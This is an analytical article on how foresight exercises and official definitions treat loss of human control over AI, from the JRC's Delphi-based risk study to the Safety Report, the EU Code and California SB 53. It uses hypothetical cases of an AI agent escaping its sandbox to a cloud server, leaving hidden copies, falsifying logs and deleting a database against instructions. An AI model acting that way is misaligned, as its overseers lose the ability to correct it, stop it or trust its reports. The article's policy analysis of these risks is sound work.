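# Loss of human control as a risk in technology foresight

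## How does a foresight exercise turn ideas about the future into a list of risks?

Loss of human control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a technology, or the decisions they have handed to it. Governments, international bodies and research groups list the dangers of coming decades, and some of these lists include loss of control, under various names and mostly in reference to artificial intelligence. Many of the lists come from foresight exercises, which are structured studies of several possible futures, meant to prepare decisions rather than predict one outcome. A risk's place on such a list depends on what the participants believe about the world and on many procedural decisions that have little to do with the risk itself.

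Foresight differs from forecasting and from keeping a risk register, which is a government's or organisation's official list of risks. If the subject were a long internet failure, a forecaster would first define the event precisely, for example as half of the EU's households losing their connection for at least three days before the end of 2030, and then estimate its probability. A foresight team would suppose that the failure had already happened and ask what follows. An official who keeps a risk register would enter something like "widespread loss of telecommunications" and score it for likelihood and impact over a fixed period.

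Registers, forecasts and foresight studies also serve different customers. Governments keep registers mainly to decide which emergencies to plan and train for. Forecasts suit a buyer whose decision depends on a date or quantity. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, mentions, for example, threat assessment for the US Air Force and the prediction of new technology by industrial firms. Foresight tends to come from policy units with a longer-term, less tightly defined remit, such as the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its study *Risks on the Horizon* (2024) ended with forty risks, including "loss of power by humans". The EU Policy Lab's news article announcing the study, also titled *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), invited policymakers to check their current and future policies against the list.

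Only part of a foresight exercise resembles standard risk assessment. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) follows the international standard ISO 31000 in dividing risk assessment into identification (finding risks and their sources), analysis (working out causes, consequences and likelihood) and evaluation (deciding whether a risk is acceptable or needs treatment). Foresight is strongest at identification, since it can bring up risks that no past data would suggest. Its contribution to evaluation is more doubtful, because ranking risks requires scores, and those scores need some basis.

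### From weak signal to listed risk

A foresight exercise usually begins with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, known as weak signals. The EU institutions have done this since 2021 through a network of more than 150 people, who submit evidence from the margins of current planning. Experts then meet in workshops to look for pieces of evidence that belong together. One weak signal identified this way was "Crashing of the internet", under which the Joint Research Centre lists a fault in a content distribution network, a fire at a cloud company, an outage at Facebook, a volcanic eruption in Tonga, unrest in Kazakhstan and Russian submarines near undersea cables. An eruption and a software fault have little in common except their effect, so someone had to decide to treat these events as one development rather than several.

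The next step is to write scenarios, which describe a future in which the signal has become reality. The Joint Research Centre's scenarios were invented newspaper articles. Disaster management professionals worked in groups of four to six. Each group chose one weak signal from a set, received a second at random, and had to imagine both coming true at once. One pairing combined the internet signal with modular manufacturing (production in small units that a company can easily rearrange). The resulting article described Austrian farmers whose barns are assembled and reinforced by AI systems, and an activist who worries about outages. The second signal was drawn at random to push participants beyond familiar ideas, though the Joint Research Centre concedes that some of the logic "is a stretch". A different draw might have put the same outage in a bank or a hospital, and would presumably have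 led to other risks.

Each group built a futures wheel from the scenario. Participants write the imagined change in the middle, its direct effects around it, the effects of those effects in the next ring, and the resulting risks and opportunities at the rim. In rough outline, one chain in the internet case begins with the internet becoming unreliable, which causes online payments to fail. People then go back to cash, and unrecorded trade grows into an illegal parallel economy. Other branches end in stronger local communities or in a European Union with less geopolitical influence.

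More than 60 participants produced ten wheels and over 350 such chains. They had to show only that one thing could lead directly to the next, not that it probably would. This looser standard is meant to catch developments that probabilistic approaches miss. The chains still call for caution, because a series of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of three links has an even chance of holding, the whole chain has a one in eight chance.

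The wheels yielded 135 indications of risk. Researchers merged similar ones into 40 risks, sorted these into ten clusters, and changed some of the names after comparing the result with existing research. The long failure of the internet is not among the 40 because it was a cause in the wheel, and only the ends of chains counted as risks. The list instead includes the result at the end of its chain, "illegal parallel economy", in the cluster "lawless society" with corruption, cybercrime and price-fixing by cartels.

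If the groups had treated the outage itself as the harm, they would probably have put it under another of the forty risks, "failure of critical infrastructure". When experts later scored the list, 53% rated infrastructure failure "crushing", the worst grade, while 65% rated a parallel economy "endurable". The same event can therefore receive either grade, depending on where in the chain of events the groups decide the risk begins.

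### What the scores measure

Risks can be ranked by likelihood, which is the chance that an event happens at all, and by impact, which is the harm it would do if it happened. Some exercises split impact into severity, meaning how badly a risk harms those it reaches, and scope, meaning how many people and generations it reaches. A day without internet might affect a whole continent but only inconvenience each person, while a bridge collapse harms far fewer people much more severely.

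The time horizon is the period over which respondents judge the risk, and their other answers can depend heavily on it. Suppose a continent-wide outage has a 2% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one outage is then about 4% over two years and about 18% over ten. If an exercise doesn't specify the period, each respondent privately picks their own.

An exercise's definition of risk determines which of these quantities it needs. Koessler and Schuett define risk as the possibility that an undesired event will occur, and note that other standards define it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. An exercise that includes probability in its definition needs it to rank risks. Official registers typically use both likelihood and impact, often on a risk matrix, which is a grid with bands for each.

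The Joint Research Centre asked its panel only about the severity and scope of each risk, using scales taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Severity runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing". Scope runs from one person, through a region or distinct group, to the whole world, then to several generations and finally to all or almost all of them. The Joint Research Centre deliberately left out likelihood and timing, arguing that very serious risks call for preparation whatever their probability and that crises can develop unexpectedly. This is a sound reason not to ignore a risk but a weaker basis for ranking risks, because a ministry choosing between backup cables and flood barriers still wants to know which it is more likely to need. The resulting order reflects how bad the panel thought each risk would be if it happened, and doesn't show which risks are most urgent.

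The Joint Research Centre turned the answers to each question into one grade by taking the most frequent answer. For the severity of poverty, 49% chose "crushing" and 44% chose "endurable", so the grade was "crushing". The median, which is the middle answer when all are ordered from mildest to worst, would have been "endurable", because on the published percentages slightly less than half the answers were in the top grade. For the scope of a loss of trust in political institutions, 32% chose the whole world and 31% chose several generations. That is a margin of about one person, since there were 92 participants, of whom 68 answered every question.

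### The Delphi survey

Those answers came from a Delphi survey, an expert survey in which participants see the others' answers and comments and may revise their own. According to Dalkey, its three features are anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary that represents the group's opinion. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Experts first make an estimate. The organisers then calculate the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer. The later questionnaires refine the estimate further. The Joint Research Centre used a "real-time" variant, in which participants could revisit their scores after seeing other participants' entries.

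The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, puts its origin in the late 1940s; Dalkey dates the repeated rounds with feedback to his work with Olaf Helmer in 1953. One early panel had seven members, four of them economists. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they had to estimate how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Experts were asked because nobody had data on this. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe the aim as getting the most reliable consensus that a group of experts can give.

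Dalkey reports from psychological research that when experts discuss a question face to face, the person who talks most sways the group, although how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation concerns the participants' own interests, and people bend their judgment to fit in. Taking the median of separate estimates avoids these problems. The median is also always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel's answers. If the true value lies above the median, every answer below the median is further from the truth, and those answers make up half the panel; the same reasoning applies if it lies below. When the true value is within the range of the answers, the median is usually closer to it than more than half of them are.

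In 1968, RAND tested whether feedback improves on the plain median. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to about 350 questions that could be looked up in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimate worse, and anonymous feedback made it better.

Nobody can look up the severity of a parallel economy that has not come about, as they could look up the answer to a question in an almanac. Dalkey divided the material used in decisions into knowledge, opinion and speculation. He placed long-range forecasting in opinion "and possibly worse", and found it hard to say how useful "refined speculation" would be to anyone.

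Agreement can mislead for the same reason. Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that a wide spread of first answers usually narrows over the rounds. Sackman thought that much of this narrowing came from group suggestion, and that organisers then presented it as consensus. The 1968 experiments are compatible with both group suggestion and movement towards the truth, because how far people moved between rounds depended on their distance from both the group's median and the true answer. When no participant knows anything about the true answer, the median's influence presumably accounts for most of the movement, and convergence does not make the panel more likely to be right.

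The choice of panel is another weakness. Sackman complained that organisers picked their "experts" unsystematically, and cited considerable evidence that in many cases lay people's results were indistinguishable from those of experts. Dalkey expected two equally competent panels to agree if their members were drawn at random from the whole pool of experts, but added that small advisory groups are probably never chosen this way. An extreme case is the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives*, an exercise of 1970–71. Its panel consisted of the agency's own employees, who put numbers on what the Soviet Union would want to improve 5 to 15 years later. Those numbers were then used in studies of future Soviet weapons. The Joint Research Centre drew on a wider group, with 45% of participants from the public sector and 28% from universities and research. Of its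 participants, 62% had dealt with risks for at least five years, though this does not mean they had experience with payment systems or artificial intelligence.

Vague wording may be the most damaging flaw, since even a carefully chosen panel cannot correct it. Participants in the Commission's survey found it hard to score risks without more context, which the Joint Research Centre had withheld to avoid steering them. They commented that "armed conflicts" could mean the wars now under way or a third World War, and that an interruption of the food supply seemed endurable if it was short but could trigger famine if it was long. "Illegal parallel economy" specifies neither a size nor a duration, so one respondent may picture builders who take cash and another the collapse of the tax system. Their scores would then look like disagreement about one risk when they had rated two different ones.

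Sackman concluded that institutions should stop using the conventional Delphi method until somebody had validated it, and he attributed its popularity to low cost, convenience and a demand for expert opinion. He had examined about 150 of several hundred studies, and acknowledged that he had suggested but not proven that most of their results were unreliable. Koessler and Schuett still strongly recommend the method to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people, mostly for collecting forecasts. A forecast of a stated event can be publicly proven wrong, but a severity score cannot be tested until the disaster happens.

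## What does "loss of human control" mean?

The fear that technology will escape its makers is older than the computer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing later cited when he wrote about the subject. In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines can act faster than the people who supervise them, so a correction may come too late to help, and that people who cannot interrupt a machine need to be very sure they gave it the right purpose. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote instead about societies that adapt their aims to the large technical systems they depend on, until it is hard to say who chose the direction.

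Wiener describes people trying to stop a machine that acts too fast for them, while Winner describes societies that have largely given up trying to control technology. Recent writing on AI makes a similar distinction between active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human oversight, and passive loss, where people stop exercising oversight. The official definitions deal mainly with active loss.

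### The official wordings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. It uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more of these systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The report distinguishes these scenarios from present cases in which an AI system does something unwanted, and it excludes passive loss of control in a footnote.

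The 2025 edition had "no clear path to regaining control" where the new one has the clause about cost. The change matters because a clear path can still be ruinous, as shutting down every large data centre in the world would be. Engineers may also see no path one day and find a cheap fix the next.

The European Union's wording is broader. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses the term for the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition sets no condition on how long the loss lasts or how hard it would be to reverse. The European Commission released the code in July 2025 as a set of voluntary commitments that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure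 their most advanced models.

The rest of the chapter narrows the definition somewhat by classing loss of control as a "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Being hard to reverse contributes to a risk's systemic nature but is not required, so a loss of control that people can easily undo might still qualify.

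The phrase "loss of control" entered Californian law with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. The law applies to "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury" among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state, normally within 15 days. The law's definitions do not include one for loss of control.

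The law also covers loss of control under a second term, "catastrophic risk". This includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and thereby contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

These texts differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Safety Report informs policymakers about a danger, the EU's Code sets out which risks developers should assess, and much of the Californian law concerns what developers must disclose. Incident reporting needs a threshold that a company's lawyers can recognise, such as an injury, but a risk assessment is made before any injury has occurred.

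### Degrees of loss

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date", and points out that a chatbot getting around one of its safety rules is technically a loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clarify the term in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They worried that a loose definition would cause false alarms over minor failures, and that officials would then miss the early signs of serious ones.

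Researchers disagree about how capable an AI system has to be for the term "loss of human control" to apply. Some reserve it for AI that is more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some definitions concern control and others oversight, which is weaker because a person can watch a system without being able to stop it. Several definitions imply that lost control is very hard or impossible to regain, but the EU's does not.

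Stix and colleagues looked at industries with longer experience of accidents and found almost nothing they could use. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a missing radioactive source. In defence, it covers stolen information, mishaps in air combat, and an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. None of these sectors has had to deal with a technology that might itself drive a loss of control.

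A review of 130 works found 40 researchers' scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions, including the EU's and the Safety Report's 2025 wording. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Of these, four ended in human extinction, two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, and two involved an engineered pandemic. The other four were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

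They compared the scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already set off. From this they derived three degrees:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Their examples include an AI coding tool that deleted a company's database against instructions.
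- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take it offline.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four strict. Stix and colleagues concluded that a deviation should not count as loss of control, even though the EU's wording, read literally, would include it. They set the lower limit at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They got this figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

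The taxonomy is useful because it gives separate names to events as different as a deleted database and the end of humanity. Its measurements are weaker than its two-axis graph suggests, because Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence and gave each scenario the same estimate on both axes. They consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these scenarios, but that leaves no place on the graph for an AI system that does little harm but that nobody can remove.

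Both axes use a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. The score is 100 × log10(damage in dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14), so damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The lower limit of $1.4 billion scores 62, although it is almost 400,000 times smaller than the maximum. The mildest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion and would score 71.

None of the 12 scenarios is close to the limit, so they cannot be used to determine where it should be. The same US assessment used $100 million for floods and earthquakes, and applying that figure here would not have changed the category of any scenario. The absence of small scenarios also does not prove that researchers exclude small events from the term. People who write about future dangers tend to choose large ones, and some of the 28 scenarios that were too vague to estimate might describe small events.

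### Where the definitions disagree

| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Code of the European Commission | SB 53 of the California Legislature | Bounded and strict loss in Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses control? | Everyone | "Humans", with no further detail | Developer or user, under "catastrophic risk" | Humans in general |
| Over what? | One or more general-purpose AI systems | An advanced general-purpose model | A frontier model | An AI system and the harm it sets off |
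| How fast? | Open, but passive loss is outside the scope | Open | A single incident, under "catastrophic risk" | Open, but human disempowerment is outside the scope |
| Can people regain control? | Only at extreme cost, or never | Possibly | No condition | With difficulty (bounded) or never (strict) |
| Must harm follow? | Not in the wording | The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market | Death or injury, for a reportable loss of control | Yes, roughly $1.4 billion or more |

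Other definitions differ on who loses control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a system straying so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to an earlier safe state. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) refers to developers who can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Suppose a hospital cannot stop an AI system that schedules its operations, but the company that built the system can. The hospital, as the operator, has lost control, but the case falls outside the Safety Report's definition because the company can still control the system.

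Few of these texts explain what control is, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a definition from safety engineering to AI. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, acts to keep a process within set limits, and has lost control once the process goes outside them. A thermostat with a faulty thermometer no longer controls a room's temperature, even though its switch works and the boiler responds. In the same way, people might have a working off-switch for an AI system and still lose control of the system because nobody tells them they need to use the switch.

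Opinions also differ on whether losing control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues cite the view that it is, because it harms people psychologically whatever happens next. Researchers more commonly regard it as a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm. The second view seems closer to how people judge other technologies. A driver whose brakes fail on an empty road, for example, has lost control of the car but may still stop unhurt. The House of Lords Library likewise notes that the impact would depend on the system's powers and objectives. An AI system connected to weapons or financial markets could do far more damage than one that sorts photographs.

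*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the Safety Report's wording on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential cases. The wording doesn't quite do that, because it sets a minimum for how hard it must be to regain control, and a system could be impossible to recover while doing very little. The paper concedes in a footnote that permanent loss of control will not always lead to catastrophe, although it expects the resulting future to be worse than it could have been.

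### Sudden and gradual loss

None of these definitions specifies how quickly control is lost, which matters to someone planning for the next thirty years. Sudden loss happens through an identifiable event, such as an AI system acting outside anyone's direction with no clear way to regain control. Gradual loss happens through many small transfers of decisions to machines, and no single event marks it.

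In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and compares them and four other risks on seven dimensions. These include whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI agent or many are involved, and whether the path from cause to effect is linear. Sudden loss comes from a single, highly competent AI and leads directly to catastrophe. Gradual loss is unintentional and emerges from many systems and people interacting in ways that are hard to trace.

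The distinction matters because sudden and gradual loss require action at different points. Chin would address sudden loss mostly at the source, for example by halting development when models approach dangerous levels of ability in AI research. Gradual loss is much harder to address at the source, because the source is capable AI, which people want for good reasons. Most of the work then has to come later, by managing how society uses AI and making sure people who lose their jobs to it can still meet their needs.

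Chin is inconsistent about whether gradual loss of control comes from AI systems that perform well or from systems that fail. The main text leaves the question open, while the summary table attributes the loss to good performance. The answer affects which remedies would work. More reliable AI would reduce a loss caused by failures but could worsen one caused by good performance, since people hand over more decisions to systems they have reason to trust.

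Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and to a large sell order, and US share prices lost almost $1 trillion and recovered within half an hour. The crash was sudden, but the handover of trading to machines, which had made it possible, took years. The example therefore also shows how hard it is to separate gradual loss from an event. Chin describes gradual loss as an accumulation of smaller disruptions until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That description leaves out the possibility that no such event ever comes, and that people eventually find they no longer decide very much.

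Chin's version of sudden loss is narrow too. It requires an AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, and then takes over. If an ordinary AI agent escaped and disabled a power grid, that would be a sudden loss in the wider sense but not in Chin's.

Active and passive loss of control can each be sudden or gradual. An AI system could weaken the oversight it is under a little every month for years, which would be active and gradual. A government could hand all its decisions on welfare payments to an AI system overnight and dismiss the officials who understood them, which would be passive and fairly sudden. The official definitions are least suited to loss that is both passive and gradual. The Safety Report covers parts of it in a separate chapter on human autonomy, and Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain.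 They acknowledge, however, that control can be lost without anyone being able to say when, and that society could already be on the way to a serious loss before any damage appears.

### An escaped agent

Suppose a company is testing how well an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, can repair software. The agent is not supposed to have internet access. On Monday it finds a flaw in the test environment, uses it to reach an outside cloud server, and keeps working there. On Wednesday the company's engineers shut it down. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $200,000.

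Under the Safety Report's 2026 wording, this incident isn't a loss of control, because the engineers regained control without extreme cost. Most people would probably still call it one. Under the 2025 wording, the classification could, strangely, change during the incident. If the engineers spent Tuesday with no idea how to stop the agent, they had no clear path to regaining control, so the incident counted as a loss of control until they found one.

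Read literally, the EU's wording covers the escape, since the company could not reliably direct its model. Whether the company also lost the ability to shut the model down depends on why two days went by. It did if the engineers noticed the escape on Monday and their commands had no effect. If they only noticed on Wednesday and their first command worked, they could have shut the agent down at any time, and the failure was in detection. Under Barrett and colleagues' engineering approach, both cases are a loss of control because the agent was outside its limits.

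A literal reading of the EU's wording may still be too broad. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters cannot have meant minor failures, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a $200,000 clean-up bill does not. They would call the escape a deviation. The company could still learn from it under the Code, which uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

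In California, the escape would not count as a reportable loss of control because it caused no death or injury. But critical safety incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out such deception, but a test of software repair has a different aim. The company could therefore have to report the escape, but only if the agent deceived it, for example by falsifying its activity logs to hide the escape.

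Other definitions include the escape more readily. It meets the definition in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* because the agent's developers could not predict or steer it. It would also meet the definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. As Stix and colleagues quote it, that definition includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would also cover many ordinary software problems.

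Small changes to the story can reverse these answers. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent accidentally disables a hospital's network and a patient dies, but the engineers still shut it down on Wednesday at little cost. The incident is now a reportable loss of control in California, but it still falls outside the Safety Report's definition. Suppose instead that nobody dies, but the agent leaves a copy of itself running on hidden servers, where it does no damage and can never be removed. This meets the Safety Report's definition because regaining control is impossible, but it falls outside California's category because nobody is hurt. On Stix and colleagues' graph, the copy would be a deviation because it costs almost nothing.

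The Safety Report's definition and California's category therefore each include events that the other leaves out, so neither is simply stricter. Survey labels such as "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" or "artificial intelligence runs wild" are looser than both, and leave respondents as much room for their own interpretations as "armed conflicts" did in the Commission's survey.

### Control by whom?

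Nearly all of these definitions assume that people should want to keep human control. One objection is that most people have never had any control over advanced AI, and that the term "human control" makes control by a few owners sound like something everybody shares. A few companies can direct, modify or shut down their models, and some governments may be able to order them to do so. If the directors of one company used an obedient AI system to seize power in a country, that country's citizens would lose control over much of their lives. But somebody would still control the AI system, so the seizure of power would not fit the Safety Report's definition. It might not fit the EU's either, since some humans could still reliably direct the model.

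Defence usage is more explicit about whose control is lost. When an adversary takes over a weapon, the armed forces call it a loss of control, even though the adversary now controls it, because they judge the loss from the point of view of whoever is supposed to hold the weapon. The Californian law similarly refers to a model evading the control of its developer or user, and leaves open whether the public would want either of them in charge.

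The two ideas are easy to confuse. Chin, for example, compares sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. Chin chose the coup because an established system quickly lost control to a powerful group with other aims, and because it was hard to prevent or reverse. The change was catastrophic for Chileans, with tens of thousands reportedly tortured. But humans controlled Chile both before and after the coup, so it would fall outside any definition that requires humans as a whole to lose control.

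The best reply to the objection is that everyone losing control differs from power passing to a few people, even when both are terrible. Human rulers need supporters, quarrel, can bargain and eventually die. Chile's military dictatorship ended after 17 years. If everyone loses control, nobody can stop the system, including the people who built it and now regret it. There may not even be a new ruler to negotiate with. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. The EU's Code also treats the two dangers separately. It names loss of control as a risk that developers must always consider, but mentions concentration of power only among the examples they should draw on when looking for further risks.

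The reply justifies having two categories but doesn't remove the objection, because protecting against one danger can increase the other. Confining the most capable models to a single guarded facility would presumably make them easier to shut down, but it would also give fewer people control of them. Someone who fears a takeover by machines might welcome that facility, while someone who fears a takeover by its owners would not. Yet both could give a high score to "loss of power by humans", the label used in the Commission's foresight study.

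## Why did a European Commission study call loss of human power an existential risk?

The Joint Research Centre called "loss of power by humans" potentially existential because of how respondents rated it in the survey behind *Risks on the Horizon*. They chose the widest scope and the worst severity more often than any other options, and the Centre gives the label to any risk with that pair of ratings. Only two others out of forty received it: environmental degradation and environmental disasters. It is less clear how respondents understood the risk, because the phrase has as much to do with legal rights for animals as with artificial intelligence.

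The study isn't Commission policy. Its opening pages include the usual notice that the contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's opinion.

### Ten invented futures

Each of the study's ten fictional newspaper articles drew on two weak signals. None of the twenty signals was about AI as such. They included a shortage of building sand, falling birth rates, devices that influence dreams, and Chinese terms entering international agreements. Six of the articles cover, in turn, the first load of Moon sand reaching Egypt, a toymaker closing for lack of children, advertisers breaking into people's dreams, people living to 125, hackers erasing an archive of environmental catastrophes, and campaigners demanding live streams of every meeting. Two more deal with legal rights for fungi and for animals. AI is central only to the remaining two.

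One of these is the article about Austrian barns, in which an activist also fears that autonomous systems will make decisions that affect cattle and residents in unexpected ways. The other describes "Your Second Self", a subscription service whose avatars study customers' old emails and then make decisions for them. An overworked campaigner is grateful for his avatar, but another customer, Marcus Hiller, loses a $2.6 million wine estate in a divorce case because his avatar relied on outdated emails.

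No AI system in any of the ten stories escapes its operators or resists being switched off. Hiller's avatar used authority he had given it. His case is a small example of passive loss of control. It would have been a good starting point for thinking about what happens when millions of people delegate decisions this way. The article's futures wheel instead had four main strands: business in virtual worlds, closed circles of opinion, dependence on imported components and raw materials, and online democracy.

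The Joint Research Centre sorted the chains from all ten wheels into 44 "potential future developments", four to six for each article. They range from "the old rule the world" to "dangerous waste is dumped off Earth". None of the 44 has AI in its title, and none is mainly about machines taking over decisions from people.

### From talking animals to loss of power

AI appears more prominently in the cluster "End of dominance of humans", which contains three of the forty risks. These are loss of power by humans, inefficient decision-making processes, and a slow pace of technological innovation. The cluster's name is much more dramatic than the last two risks, and respondents remarked that inefficient decision-making is already widespread.

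The Joint Research Centre introduces the cluster with two different concerns. One is a movement for "eco-democracy", which seeks legal rights and political representation for animals and ecosystems. Its most ambitious form would give humans, animals and the environment equal legal standing. The other is growing dependence on technology. People who rely on AI may make poor decisions if they overlook its faults, and AI that surpasses human abilities could shift the balance of power. The Centre lists "a loss of control" among the threats from AI but does not define it.

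The study then uses five of the 44 developments as examples of how the cluster's risks could arise: better rights for animals, stricter protection of habitats, a strong research focus on green technology, more available information, and virtual democracy. Only the passage on animal rights names loss of human power as the result. In the other examples, habitat protection and green research slow innovation in other fields, while too much information and online politics lead to bad decisions. AI comes up at this last point, as a source of hidden bias. Since these are only examples, the workshops may have identified other ways that humans could lose power.

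The scenario begins with an article set in 2054. A company has sold almost 60 million "humal" helmets, which let people talk to their pets. Thirty-four countries approve a law abolishing the slavery of animals and plants, and the article suggests that each species might get its own representatives in democratic bodies. The workshop participants thought that opponents could emigrate to countries that put humans first, that governments might have to pay reparations for past injustices to other species, and that restrictions on what people may eat could cause widespread malnutrition. Humans would also have to share political power that they now hold alone.

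That is a loss of power in the ordinary sense, but not a loss of human control over technology, because the helmets in the story work as intended and nobody has trouble switching them off.

The two concerns probably ended up under one name because of how the researchers built the list. They used Grounded Theory, which derives categories from the collected material instead of starting with a hypothesis, and they merged similar entries as they went. The category "loss of power by humans" is broad enough to include both a parliament with seats for dolphins and an AI system that nobody can stop, even though policies that would prevent one would do nothing about the other.

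Before the survey, the Joint Research Centre had testers think aloud and paraphrase the questions, to make sure that people from different fields understood them in the same way. Respondents still seem to have understood this risk in two different ways. The reasons they gave for thinking it manageable included that machines could be deactivated, and that humans write the laws on animal rights and could limit their effects. It is not known how many respondents held each reading.

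Respondents could also suggest missing risks. The Centre regarded most suggestions as narrower versions of existing entries and counted only three as new: aliens, a shift in culture-based values, and loss of cultural heritage. Uncontrolled AI wasn't one of them, presumably because either the respondents or the researchers thought the list already covered it.

### The grid

The survey took its two scales from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. Bostrom argues that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in such risks has enormous expected value (the value of a benefit multiplied by its probability). Calling a risk existential therefore suggests that it deserves unusual effort.

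The Joint Research Centre uses Bostrom's examples to explain a grid of five levels of scope and three of severity. A fatal car crash has personal scope, a genocide local scope, and the thinning of the ozone layer global scope. Population ageing is "trans-generational" because it affects several generations, and the destruction of cultural heritage is "pan-generational" because it affects all or almost all of them. In severity, the loss of one beetle species is imperceptible, a dark age is endurable, and a deadly, painful plague is crushing.

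A risk is existential only if its scope is pan-generational and its severity is crushing, which is one of the fifteen possible combinations of scope and severity. A risk with any other combination of at least global scope and at least endurable severity is globally catastrophic.

The second category, "globally catastrophic", covers 29 of the forty risks. Three more are classed as existential, and eight fall in neither category. The 29 include war, price-fixing by cartels and, under the rule, the loss of the EU's lead in green technology, although 37% of respondents thought the effects of that loss would be imperceptible. Since "globally catastrophic" is applied so broadly, a reader may reasonably wonder how literally to take "existential".

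Bostrom's scheme also has a third dimension, probability, which the survey deliberately left out. A respondent who considered human loss of power almost impossible could therefore, without contradiction, give it the top grade on both of the other dimensions.

### What the panel answered

The table shows how the rule worked for six of the risks, with the shares that the study's text reports for the relevant grades.

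| Risk | Several generations | All or almost all generations | Crushing | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental degradation | – | 68% | 80% | Potentially existential |
| Loss of power by humans | – | 53% | 50% | Potentially existential |
| Environmental disasters | 48% | 25% | 79% | Potentially existential |
| Armed conflicts | 42% | – | 71% | Globally catastrophic |
| Civil wars in the European Union | 49% | – | 65% | Globally catastrophic |
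| Poverty | 49% | 23% | 49% | Globally catastrophic |

Loss of human power reached the top cell because of its scope. A slight majority of respondents expected it to affect all or almost all generations, while the largest group expected the effects of armed conflict to last for several generations. Far more respondents rated armed conflict "crushing" than gave that rating to loss of human power. On severity alone, loss of power would rank eighth, behind the two environmental risks, armed conflict, civil war in the EU, the collapse of democratic governments, an interruption of the food supply, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

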